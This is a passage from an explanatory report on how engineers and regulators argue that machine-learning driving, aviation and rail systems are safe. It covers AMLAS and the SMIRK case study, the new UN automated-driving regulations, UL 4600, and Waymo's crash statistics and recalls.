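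This is good evidence that engineers can work out how many misses a car tolerates. The benefit of a higher tolerance depends on how correlated the misses are. The simulated car stopped within 56 frames. If the lidar calculation required 24 misses in 56 frames, the chance of a harmful sequence would be almost two million times lower if misses were independent, but unchanged if they were perfectly correlated.

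Czarnecki and Kuwajima add that a safety case relying on both a camera and a lidar has to model their simultaneous failures explicitly. They also limit the method to systems in which engineers can read what one part passes to the next, such as a list of detected objects. In a system made mainly of neural networks, the parts may exchange arrays of numbers that nobody can interpret. Engineers then cannot define a missed car at any point inside the system, so they have no miss rate to put into the formula.

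### A complete safety case in a simulator

ISCaP also does not explain why anyone should trust the measured miss rate. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for that part of the argument. AMLAS has six stages, from defining the component's role to installing it in the wider system. Each stage ends with a GSN pattern, which developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. The method mainly covers models trained on labelled data before release.

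AMLAS explicitly assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system, including the acceptable level of risk, are correct. The system's own safety case has to justify that assumption. Developers then turn these requirements into measurable targets, as in the stop-sign example. For a pedestrian detector, one target might be that the box it draws around each person is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.

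Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. They published the code, the images and the safety case, which contains all 34 artefacts that AMLAS prescribes, including requirements, data sets, development logs, test results and arguments.

| AMLAS stage | What the SMIRK team did |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the scope | Identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason |
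| 2. Set requirements | Turned the hazards into numerical limits, such as missing at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
| 3. Manage the data | Generated separate images for development, internal testing and final verification |
| 4. Train the model | Trained a detector and checked it on the internal test images |
| 5. Verify the model | Had engineers who did not develop the detector test it on the verification images |
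| 6. Deploy the model | Tested the whole braking system in simulated scenarios and logged the errors to expect |

The team chose a very narrow ODD. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. The team trained the detector on three of the simulator's eight human figures and used five basic shapes, such as cones and cubes, to represent objects that should not trigger the brakes.

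When the radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to the detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It usually reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the object is something new. In that case, the car leaves the decision to brake to the driver. A final set of simple rules rejects impossible results, such as flying pedestrians.

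The detector failed one of its requirements on the verification images until the team added the autoencoder:

| | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-frame sequences with at least two misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row has two limits because the paper's written requirement allows such sequences 1% of the time, but its results use a limit of 3%. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all its requirements, which is true only with the 3% limit.

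The autoencoder rejected all the basic shapes. Within 80 metres, it removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 misses, all of them within 50 metres of the car. In the team's breakdown by type of pedestrian, 2,546 of these extra misses were images of a single figure, a male construction worker who was not in the training data. The autoencoder seems to have treated him as an unfamiliar object. If the three figures in the verification images appeared equally often at close range, the system missed him in between 8% and 9% of his close-range images, which is above the 7% limit. The average over all three figures does not show this, and the team names children as the most troublesome group.

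These misses also come in runs. With the autoencoder, the system missed about 2% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If the misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more of them, but 2.3% did. The braking system's design makes these runs longer, because once the autoencoder has rejected an object, the software keeps treating it as unfamiliar, whatever later images contain. This policy makes sense for a traffic cone, but if the system wrongly rejects a construction worker, it will ignore him for the rest of the approach. The misses are then perfectly correlated, as in the lidar example.

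The tests of the whole system did not reveal the problem. From 2,430 possible combinations of factor values, the team chose 25 pedestrian scenarios that together covered every pair of values. It also tested 13 scenarios with basic shapes. The car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. The car never braked for a shape. The team then repeated the scenarios with small random changes, again successfully. But only four of the 25 scenarios featured the construction worker, so he appeared in just eight runs. If the system ignored him in one approach out of 12, it would still have an even chance of responding to him in all eight.

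SMIRK's argument also has no equivalent of ISCaP's calculation. The team adapted its limits from earlier work on pedestrian detection. One limit, taken from an example in AMLAS, requires the detector to find 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. The team checked that this was adequate for SMIRK, first in a feasibility analysis and then in system tests, but did not derive it from an acceptable rate of collisions. A reviewer can therefore trace how the team met the 93% limit but cannot tell what would happen to pedestrians if it were 90% or 96%.

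Borg and colleagues report that they spent a lot of time agreeing on what counted as an error. For example, the standard scoring method counts a false detection if the detector's box overlaps the correct one by less than half, even though braking would be the right response. The team first fed whole images to the autoencoder, which detected nightfall or heavy fog but not a cone in the road, because the cone changed too little of the image. They switched the autoencoder off within 10 metres of the car because it was so unreliable at that range. The industrial partners were also very reluctant to be named in anything that might suggest legal liability, so the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what.

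They also found that simulated images give a detector little practice at recognising things that are not people. Ordinary recordings are full of bins, bushes and road signs, but a simulator contains only what someone puts in it. The detector learned to tell people from basic shapes only after the team added images of cylinders to its training data. This limitation also made a complete safety case feasible, because the team could find every kind of object the car might meet in the simulator's catalogue.

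## What do certifiers of cars, aircraft and trains ask for?

SMIRK's developers knew every object in their simulated world, and no regulator had to approve their safety case. A company that wants to sell driverless cars does not know every object that its cars will meet, and in much of the world it needs official approval. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first two international regulations for fully automated driving. Both require the manufacturer to write a safety case and an assessor to judge it. Neither lists failures that a car must avoid or sets a crash rate that it must achieve.

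### One set of requirements, two treaties

The UN wrote two regulations because countries approve cars in different ways. In the EU, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, whereas American manufacturers certify their own. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, describes how the technical requirements, which the drafters developed in parallel, take effect under two separate treaties:

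| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Parties include | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals | A template that each country can adopt through its own law |
| Who assesses the safety case | The authority that approves vehicle types | An assessor chosen under national rules |

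The binding version is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Both versions cover cars that need a driver to take over when asked and cars that never do. Neither covers ordinary driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control.

Manufacturers have four main duties:

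- They write a safety case arguing that the car poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- They run a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks, from design until the cars leave service. Auditors check it periodically.
- They test the car in simulation, on a track and on roads, and show that the tests are credible.
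- They monitor the cars in use and report dangerous events to the authorities.

The safety case starts from the operational design domain (ODD). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that manufacturers must describe the ODD's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and traffic. Regulators then audit whether the company's scenarios cover the conditions it could reasonably foresee, and they can also run their own tests. A proposed explanation of the provision on those tests, summarised by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, would let the assessor choose scenarios inside the ODD, at its edge or beyond it. A test beyond the edge shows whether the car detects that it has left the conditions its safety case covers.

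The reporting rules are the main provision for failures nobody foresaw, so it matters which events companies must report. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the American car industry, complained that the January draft would count any injury needing "medical attention", even if someone only bought a bandage at a pharmacy. In April, the engineering society SAE pointed out an omission, in a proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. A car that cannot continue is supposed to reach a "mitigated risk condition", usually by stopping, and the company must report a failure to do so. But the draft did not require a report if the car stopped successfully in an unsafe place, so a car that parked itself on a level crossing might have gone unreported under that provision.

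Crashes are also rare, so a regulator who waits for them learns slowly. The European Commission has studied earlier warning signs, using recordings of human drivers that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best measure was the distance to the vehicle ahead, which scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This means it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The measure is useful for human drivers, whose crashes often involve following too closely. It may be less useful for an automated car that keeps a safe distance from the vehicles it detects but fails to detect one.

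### Why there is no pass mark

Sidley quotes a requirement that the car's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision". No test could establish that a car meets such an absolute requirement. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the working group on automated driving told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

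A single numerical safety target would be hard to choose because a motorway car and a city taxi face different dangers. The same crash rate could be lenient for the first and unattainable for the second. A target would also be hard to verify before release, since demonstrating even the human death rate takes 275 million miles without a death. The American regulator, NHTSA, has acknowledged that the data and methods for numerical performance standards do not exist yet. An annex to the EU's 2022 approval rules (available on EUR-Lex) suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but only as an indication. By the rule of three, showing that rate with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death.

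The manufacturer therefore has to explain what "competent and careful" means for its car. The UN forum is preparing guidance that it may adopt in March 2027. A proposed passage in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would allow several approaches without presuming any is better. Some compare the car with a reference driver, while others examine its behaviour directly.

UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping, defines an imaginary reference driver for cases where another car cuts in. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the danger, then 0.75 seconds to start braking, then 0.6 seconds to reach full braking, a deceleration of 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If the other car is 10 m/s slower and holds its speed, the driver needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid hitting it. An automated car would be expected to avoid a collision if the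 gap were 25 metres but not if it were 15.

This is a clear test, and a computer should pass it easily because it can react in less than 1.15 seconds. The test assumes that the car has seen the other vehicle. People rarely mistake a lorry for a bridge, so a model of their reaction times doesn't cover a detector that makes this mistake. *Goal-based regulation*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, warns that rules of this type risk covering only what is easiest to measure, and gives the careful human driver as its example.

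The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also dislikes the human benchmark, because nobody can yet measure it. It would prefer regulators to rely for now on the absence of unreasonable risk. But nobody can measure that either, and the comparison with a human at least gives reviewers something to ask about. The Alliance has a stronger objection, which is that the draft gives no guidance on how many scenarios are enough. As the arithmetic of coverage showed, the answer depends on how the developer divides the world into scenarios, so two honest companies' answers could differ by a factor of a thousand.

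### Who is able to judge?

When a rule has no pass mark, the outcome depends heavily on the assessor. The Alliance claims that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft called for. It represents the companies under assessment, which would rather avoid review before release, but it is probably right that qualified assessors are scarce. The draft also required an independent review but did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation.

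Governments began listing problems with Regulation No. 185 within months of its adoption. Britain found that some requirements had no instructions for assessing them and that some instructions matched no requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan raised the problem of "end-to-end" cars, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to steering. Investigators may be unable to reconstruct why such a car crashed, and it has no separate detector whose miss rate could be used to calculate a crash rate. The Netherlands has suggested auditing how companies manage their AI so that authorities don't have to approve every new version of a model. That would be practical, but authorities would have to trust the company's process when retraining might have made a detector worse.

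Countries that use the non-binding version can go further or do nothing. China told the forum that its national rule would add more detailed provisions to the UN draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs. According to Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own law, because American vehicle standards must be specific and objective. NTEA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* describes a voluntary programme NHTSA proposed, which included independent assessments. NHTSA has since withdrawn it, as Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA proposes updates to federal brake standards for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The agency is now collecting comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

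### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, is largely a tool for helping assessors notice what is missing from a safety case of several hundred pages. Koopman, who described the heavy-tail problem, was its principal author. Like the UN rules, it requires a safety case and sets no pass mark, but it adds long lists of prompts about things that developers have forgotten before, from unusual road users to maintenance mistakes. Developers must always address some prompts and can set others aside if they record a good reason.

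The prompts are still a list, and the next surprise may not be on it. UL 4600 deals with this by attaching measurements to the claims. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that the car leaves at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist, except once in 100,000 passes. The company would keep measuring this on the road. If the car came too close once in 10,000 passes, the claim would be false, even if no cyclist had been hurt. The standard calls such a measurement a safety performance indicator. It can show that the argument is flawed without anyone knowing the cause, and long before crash statistics would. It misses any cyclist the car didn't detect, unless another sensor or a later review of the recordings finds them.

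### A runway has four corners

Aviation engineers have a stricter version of the specification problem. Under DO-178C, developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a substitute called learning assurance, which moves much of the checking from the code to the data and the training:

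1. Developers define the conditions in which the network will work and what the data must contain.
2. They check that the data is accurate, complete for those conditions and representative of them, and keep separate sets for training and testing.
3. They train the network and measure how well it performs on data it has not seen.
4. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and check that the conversion has not changed its behaviour.
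5. They verify the data and the training again, independently, and then test the whole system against its original requirements.

In 2020, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean worked through the example of a system that uses a camera to guide an aircraft's landing. A neural network estimates whether a runway is in view and where its four corners are. Conventional software then combines the results from successive images.

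Runway detection is easier to check than pedestrian detection because the positions and dimensions of runways are published. Engineers can calculate where the corners should appear in a test image, and ordinary software can reject four corners that could not belong to the right runway. It is still hard to show that the system is reliable enough. If the network made no mistakes on a million independent images, the rule of three would bound its error rate at 3 in a million. At ten images a second, that allows about one error every nine hours. For large aircraft, a "major" failure, which is two grades below a catastrophic one, should occur at most about once in 100,000 hours. The software that filters the network's output has to make up the difference, and such filters are weakest against errors that persist from one image to the next.

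Aviation software has levels of rigour from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would be minor. In a study of a network that reads airport signs, Dmitriev and colleagues (2023) argued that one network could meet the requirements of level D, and that two dissimilar networks checking each other could meet level C. The study demonstrated a method and did not result in a certificate. The level C argument also assumes that the two networks fail on different images, and Knight and Leveson's results with 27 programs give reason to doubt that assumption.

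EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has. Its 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning this approach into formal rules. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard on machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, which focuses on systems that finish learning before they enter service.

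In 2020, the American authorities certified Garmin's Autoland, which can land a light aircraft if the pilot collapses. It finds the runway using satellite navigation and a stored database, so it doesn't have to recognise it by sight.

### The fence around the railway

Driverless trains have carried passengers for decades, including on Copenhagen's metro since it opened in 2002. Its trains don't need to recognise pedestrians because fences, tunnels and platform doors keep people off the track. The operator has, in effect, limited what the trains can encounter enough to make a complete specification possible.

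The German research project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens Mobility from 2022 to 2024, studied how to get approval for a driverless regional train that detects obstacles with AI. A regional line has level crossings, fallen trees and trespassers, and nobody can fence all of it. The researchers organised the safety argument around the ODD. They described what the train could meet on such a line, then tied the requirements, test scenarios and evidence to that description. The project developed methods and a demonstration, but did not put a driverless train into public service.

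Under European rail law, developers can show that a risk is acceptable by following an established code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. For explicit estimates, the law limits technical failures that could directly kill many people to at most one per billion operating hours, and those that could kill a single person to at most one per 10 million. Test running could not show that an obstacle detector meets either limit.

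Comparison looks easier, because a detector would naturally be compared with a human driver, whose performance is a low standard to meet. At 160 km/h, a train braking at 1 m/s² needs almost a kilometre to stop, and a driver can rarely pick out a person on the track from that far away. A detector could therefore match the driver and still fail to prevent most collisions. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the public will forgive a machine for the accidents it forgives in a driver. The 2011 version of EN 50128, the European standard for conventional rail software, advised against using AI even in the supporting role of correcting faults, at any of the four safety integrity levels.

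### Eye scans and reactors

Medical regulators have approved far more AI than transport regulators have. The United States had authorised over 1,000 AI medical devices by early 2025. Medical regulators can often do without a specification because they can compare a device's answers with those of experts on the kind of patients it is meant for. In 2018, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and decides whether to refer the patient, without a doctor reading the image. The trial enrolled 900 people at ordinary clinics. The device found 87.2% of those with the disease, against a target of 85%, and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, against a target of 82.5%.

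A pass mark is therefore possible, and it can be modest because, although a missed case is serious, the disease usually develops slowly and the patient can be tested again the following year. A pedestrian detector that missed 13% of people for the car's entire approach would be unusable. The trial was also quick compared with road testing because about a quarter of the patients had the disease, whereas a driverless car might drive for years between the events that matter.

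The FDA also has an unusual way of handling updates. A manufacturer can submit a plan stating which changes it expects to make to its model, how it will test each one and what result would be good enough. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. The manufacturer therefore commits to a test before anyone knows whether the new version passes, which is a stronger commitment than a car company makes when it merely treats each update as an improvement.

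Nuclear regulators have the longest experience with safety cases and have accepted the least AI. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) describes engineers using AI to plan maintenance and simulate materials, and researchers working on reactors that would need few or no operators. It reports few concrete measures to govern this work. The AI safety cases it cites are for hypothetical systems, and Verma and Williams doubt that the traditional approach can supply the certainty a reactor requires. The industry usually backs up a component it can't fully trust with a simpler one. The Sizewell B power station in England, for example, has a computer-based system to shut down the reactor and a backup that does not use software. An AI that advises operators could fit into such an arrangement fairly easily, but one that replaced the backup would not fit.

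### Safe anyway

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The fire probably started when leaking fuel reached a hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

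Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. When BAE Systems handed over its work, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% had not been classified, but the customer and the independent adviser accepted the work.

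Leveson, who developed STPA, drew a more general conclusion in a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification. People who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and they will usually find some. She argued that the form of a safety case encourages this confirmation bias because it states the conclusion at the top of the page. She would rather engineers spent their effort looking for ways the system could cause harm. Her objection is particularly worrying when no list of failures exists, because the team can then choose which dangers to discuss instead of having to explain each entry.

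Defenders of safety cases accept much of this. Tim Kelly, who did much to develop GSN, had published a catalogue of bad safety cases in 2008, including ones that engineers write to excuse a finished design and ones that nobody reads afterwards. Defenders reply that the Nimrod team would have been just as complacent filling in a checklist, and that a written argument at least gives a sceptic something specific to challenge. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep the documents, but he wanted them to be shorter and written by people who knew the aircraft, and he proposed calling them "risk cases". Britain's military still requires a safety case for its aircraft, under the regulation *RA1205 Issue 8*.

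The defenders are probably right that any method can become a ritual. But Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, so an opportunity to object was not enough. Someone who knows how to find flaws in the argument has to be responsible for looking for them.

### Trying to break the argument

Eliminative argumentation makes the attack part of the safety case. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed it at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Confidence in a claim comes from listing the reasons it might be false and eliminating them one by one, instead of piling up results that agree with it. The reviewer looks for defeaters in three places: the claim, the evidence and the step between them. Applied to the claim that SMIRK brakes for pedestrians within its ODD, the exercise might begin like this:

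| Possible defeater | What a reviewer would find | Eliminated? |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false, because the car ignores some kind of pedestrian | The system wrongly rejected a construction worker in many images | No |
| The evidence is bad, because the test images repeat the training images | The team generated the two sets separately | Yes |
| The step is weak, because passing 25 scenarios proves little about each kind of pedestrian | The construction worker appeared in only four | No |

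The published safety case contains all the information in the middle column, but concludes that the system met its requirements. The same data look much less reassuring if one starts from the possible defeaters.

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of those identified, here one out of three. This fraction works reasonably well for tracking progress but poorly for comparing systems. If the reviewer had split the doubt about images into three smaller ones and dismissed them all, the score would have been three out of five with no new evidence. The fraction also leaves out defeaters that nobody thought of.

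Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in 2020, is stricter about each step of the argument. Developers must state everything else that has to be true for a step to work, so that the claims below it together leave no gap. They must also separate what a piece of evidence measures from what they want to conclude. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies the method to cars. One branch of its argument concerns monitoring in service and uses an audit report as evidence. The report directly supports the claim that the company's documented monitoring techniques passed the audit. The argument then moves to the more useful claim that the monitoring process is appropriate. A reviewer should challenge that move, because the documents might be excellent while the cars fail to record near misses.

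Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose auditors pass 95% of good monitoring processes and 60% of bad ones. A reviewer who was 50% confident that a process was good should be only 61% confident after it passes. If auditors passed just 5% of bad processes, a pass would justify 95% confidence. Audits tend to be used in safety cases as though they were this reliable. Checking whether they are would require knowing how often auditors approve processes that later turn out to be bad.

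The search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety argument, ends when nobody can identify a remaining doubt that would change the decision. Developers then record the doubts they could not remove and argue that these are minor. A reviewer who already believed the Nimrod was safe could have reached that point quickly. Regulators could test how well reviewers find flaws by planting known ones in a safety case before review. If the reviewers found only three of ten planted flaws, finding few real ones would be weak evidence that the case was sound.

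## Have these arguments held up on the road?

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has driven far enough to test these arguments. By June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles in five American cities with nobody at the wheel, and they had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They have also driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and through roadworks on freeways. The school bus and roadworks problems continued after Waymo's first software fix for each.

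### Three serious crashes instead of 58

On its safety page, Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences it publishes. The ranges allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
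| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Anyone injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. The benchmark for injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

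Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that their comparison after 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes. That figure has barely changed while the mileage has grown 38-fold. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) split the crashes into 11 types after 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In the latest data, 15 such crashes injured someone, against an expected 404. The reduction in rear-end crashes was much smaller, with 88 against an expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In many of them, another driver presumably ran into a Waymo.

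*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types for all American driverless operators with the mix for human drivers, which requires no mileage data. Intersection crashes make up a smaller share of the driverless total, as expected if they have fallen more than other crashes. This supports the pattern but can't confirm the size of the reduction.

### How wrong could the benchmark be?

The transport journalist Andrew Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. The company's own description of its method identifies several weak points, and the effects of some can be estimated.

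Waymo assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and raises the human benchmark to compensate. Without that adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction from 82% to 74%. The benchmark for serious injuries has no such adjustment. But Waymo counts a serious-injury crash only if it can obtain the police report, so its count of three could rise. If that count doubled, the reduction would still be 90%.

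The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, partly addresses the related objection that Waymo does better because its cars are newer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for all drivers over 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars. Some careful drivers may match Waymo on serious crashes, but they would need a rate about a nineteenth of the average, or a seventh at the end of the range least favourable to Waymo.

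Another objection is that driverless taxis often have no occupants to injure. Waymo replies convincingly that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the reduction in airbag crashes is the same 82%.

Crashes that a Waymo causes without touching anyone are a harder gap to close. If one stops in an odd place and two other cars collide while avoiding it, Waymo leaves the crash out, because police data on human drivers also omit vehicles that made no contact. This is consistent, but it favours driverless cars if they stop in odd places more often than people do.

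### The record on deaths

Waymo says it has not driven enough to reach a statistical conclusion about deaths, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. Its mileage has almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure was for a test with no deaths. If each of Waymo's three serious crashes had killed one person, the rate would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate in their report. That comparison is rough, since the national rate includes freeways and counts each death once, not once for each vehicle in the crash. Still, it shows that little can be concluded from three crashes. Fewer serious crashes probably mean fewer deaths, but the data don't show how many fewer.

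Waymo also cites a study in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each human driver with the Waymo software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these crashes all involved human drivers, so they contain no information about fatal mistakes that only software would make. The list of pre-crash situations behind ISCaP's residual has the same limitation.

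The mileage also combines many versions of the software. More than a third of the miles were driven in the first half of 2026. Waymo says, correctly, that dividing the data by version would leave too few crashes for a useful comparison, but a combined average can hide a bad update.

### A courtesy that misfired

American drivers must usually stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for these buses and then driving on too early. Waymo gave its own account of the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. A recall here is a formal notice of a safety defect, which Waymo can usually fix by sending its cars new software.

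The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. In mid-September, Waymo widely deployed a new release that changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved out of the way.

Any list of driving hazards would include a stopped school bus, and an analyst using STPA might also have written down "releases the brakes too soon". An analyst would have found it much harder to foresee that a change to the prediction software would activate an old courtesy feature at the wrong moment. The failure undermined the claim that the new version was at least as safe as the old one, and it did not show up in crash statistics because nobody was hit.

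On 22 September 2025, Waymo's monitoring found the first known case of one of its cars illegally passing a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. By then, Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents, and it asked Waymo to stop driving when pupils travel (email from NHTSA's Tanya Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused, saying its fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

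On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus, then asked a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars in unclear situations, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Remote assistance is a common way to handle unfamiliar situations, but in this case the car asked for help at the right moment and got the wrong answer. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so Waymo might have met an average-driver standard that morning while breaking the law.

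In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so the fix did not end the problem. It may well have helped, though, because the period after the repair was much longer. There were eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the repair, and about 50 weeks between the repair and NHTSA's query. If 60% of incidents came after the repair, the weekly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters.

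### Seven cars through the same cones

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered freeway construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes and then resumed it. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explained that the software had failed to recognise the roadworks or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

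The clusters suggest that the failures are not independent. Cars that share software may all misread the same row of cones, whereas one person's misreading is a single mistake. Thirteen entries on three days are therefore closer to three observations of the road than to 13, and one badly marked site could put many cars at risk in an afternoon.

Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips again, updated every car by 29 June and began returning to freeways. The new software was supposed to recognise roadworks better and slow down when uncertain. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. It also describes a separate incident in which a car briefly used the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

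California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles, but it has no permanent remedy yet. It reported no collisions or injuries. Waymo's safety page could not have revealed the problem in any case, because its comparison leaves out freeways.

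Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably handle roadworks and emergency vehicles. Waymo had eight incidents in 37 days, or about one every five days. To show by driving alone, with 95% confidence, that a new fix had cut that rate by 90%, it would need about 139 days without an incident at the same daily freeway mileage, even if incidents were independent. A smaller test fleet with human drivers would take longer. Waymo could save time by staging many kinds of road closure on a test track, but someone would then have to argue that these represent the closures the cars will meet on the road.

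### When slowing down or pulling over is wrong

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. The detection worked, but the car's response was wrong. Waymo stopped operating that day at times and places with a high risk of such floods, and decided on a recall four days later, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records. Narrowing the ODD in this way is much quicker than repairing software, but it works only as well as the company can predict where the water will be.

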